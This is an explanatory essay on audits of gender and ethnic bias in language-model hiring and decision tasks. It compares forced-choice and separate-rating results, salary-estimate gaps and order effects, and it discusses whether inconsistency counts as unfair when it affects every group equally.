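*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, summarises Rozado's earlier résumé study. Models chose the woman more often when they had to pick between a man and a woman with matched qualifications, but the results were close to equal when they rated the résumés one at a time. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), the study covered 22 models and 70 professions, and nearly every model preferred women.

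Rozado's new experiments covered 20 models and 24 kinds of decision. Every pair of applicants appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time. In 12 decisions where being chosen was good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. Removing the gender field but leaving the names reduced this to 54.1%. In 12 decisions where being chosen was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose the woman 48.7% of the time. The effects of ethnicity were tiny.

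The preference for women and the association with men come from tests that measure different things. A pronoun test measures which gender a model assigns to an unnamed engineer, so the share of men among engineers in the training text is relevant. In a hiring test, the model judges which of two engineers, a man and a woman, is better. A model could make 80% of unnamed engineers men and still slightly prefer the woman in a hiring test, perhaps because of later training to avoid disadvantaging women. As with Mary and James, a forced choice would then magnify a slight preference that separate ratings barely show.

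Part of the apparent contradiction also comes from comparing older models with newer ones, which no longer consistently make their characters male. For example, 60% of GPT-5.4's characters are female.

Other hiring audits also find a preference for women in selection, but not in pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate each person's salary. They also summarise earlier audits, including those by An and others, Karvonen and Marks, and Wilson and Caliskan.

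| Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two résumés | Women chosen more often | Rozado's earlier study |
| Rate résumés one at a time | Close to equal | Rozado's earlier study |
| Score about 361,000 résumés | Higher for women, lower for Black men | An and others, 2025 |
| Decide whom to interview, with realistic details about the job | Up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants | Karvonen and Marks, 2025 |
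| Retrieve résumés using embeddings | Female names favoured in only 11.1% of cases | Wilson and Caliskan, 2024 |
| Estimate a salary | 0.98 to 2.82% higher for men | Keita and colleagues |

The salary gap appeared for all five models, whether they played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. However, the male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names and pronouns, with men described in words such as "decisive" and women in words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues separated the two influences in a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models. Wording such as "decisive" raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

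Salary estimates also resemble pronoun predictions more than hiring decisions do. A model that estimates what someone will earn may reproduce the pay gap in its training data, even if it would rate a male and a female applicant equally. An employer using the same model for both tasks could therefore shortlist slightly more women and then offer them slightly less money. Testing only the shortlist would miss the lower offers.

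Most of these audits used models from 2025 or earlier, and the one by Keita and colleagues included GPT-3.5. The preference for women in selection has appeared in enough different audit designs to be believable for that generation of models, but an employer using a newer model needs a new test.

### Is inconsistency unfair if it affects every group equally?

In Rozado's favourable decisions, the models chose the candidate listed first 57.2% of the time, so order mattered about as much as gender. This puts the candidate listed second at a disadvantage, but it doesn't disadvantage men or women as a group if each is listed first equally often.

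Rozado distinguishes group fairness, which concerns outcomes across groups, from individual fairness, which emphasises consistent and impartial treatment of each person. The order effect is unfair by the second standard. A rejected applicant can reasonably expect a reason related to the application, and another applicant of the same gender benefiting from the same error does not make up for the rejection. Widespread use makes the problem worse, because if many employers used the same model and listed applicants alphabetically, the same people could be rejected repeatedly, whereas human recruiters would make different mistakes.

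A lottery is a respectable way to choose between two equally good applicants for one job. Random errors in choosing between nearly equal applicants have much the same effect. They don't repeatedly exclude people of one race or gender, which is a large part of what makes discrimination so harmful. Human decisions vary too, so rejecting every inconsistent model could mean keeping a human process that is even less consistent.

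The lottery argument works only if the candidates really are about equal and the order really is random. It doesn't work for emergency calls, where a caller in danger needs the right priority and gains nothing from an error in someone else's favour.

Equal overall outcomes also don't excuse a model that responds to gender in opposite ways. Suppose an employer advertises the same job in two wordings, and a model chooses between equally qualified men and women. The model always picks the man under one wording and the woman under the other. Each gender gets half of the jobs, as it would with a coin toss. But every rejected applicant would have been hired if their gender had been different, which is not true of a coin toss. Volatility risk, applied to the probability of choosing a man, is 1 for the model and 0 for the coin toss.

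The first model discriminates against each person it rejects, even though its errors balance. Rozado recommends averaging several decisions with the candidates in random order. This would deal with the order effect, but the model would still pick the man after one wording and the woman after the other.
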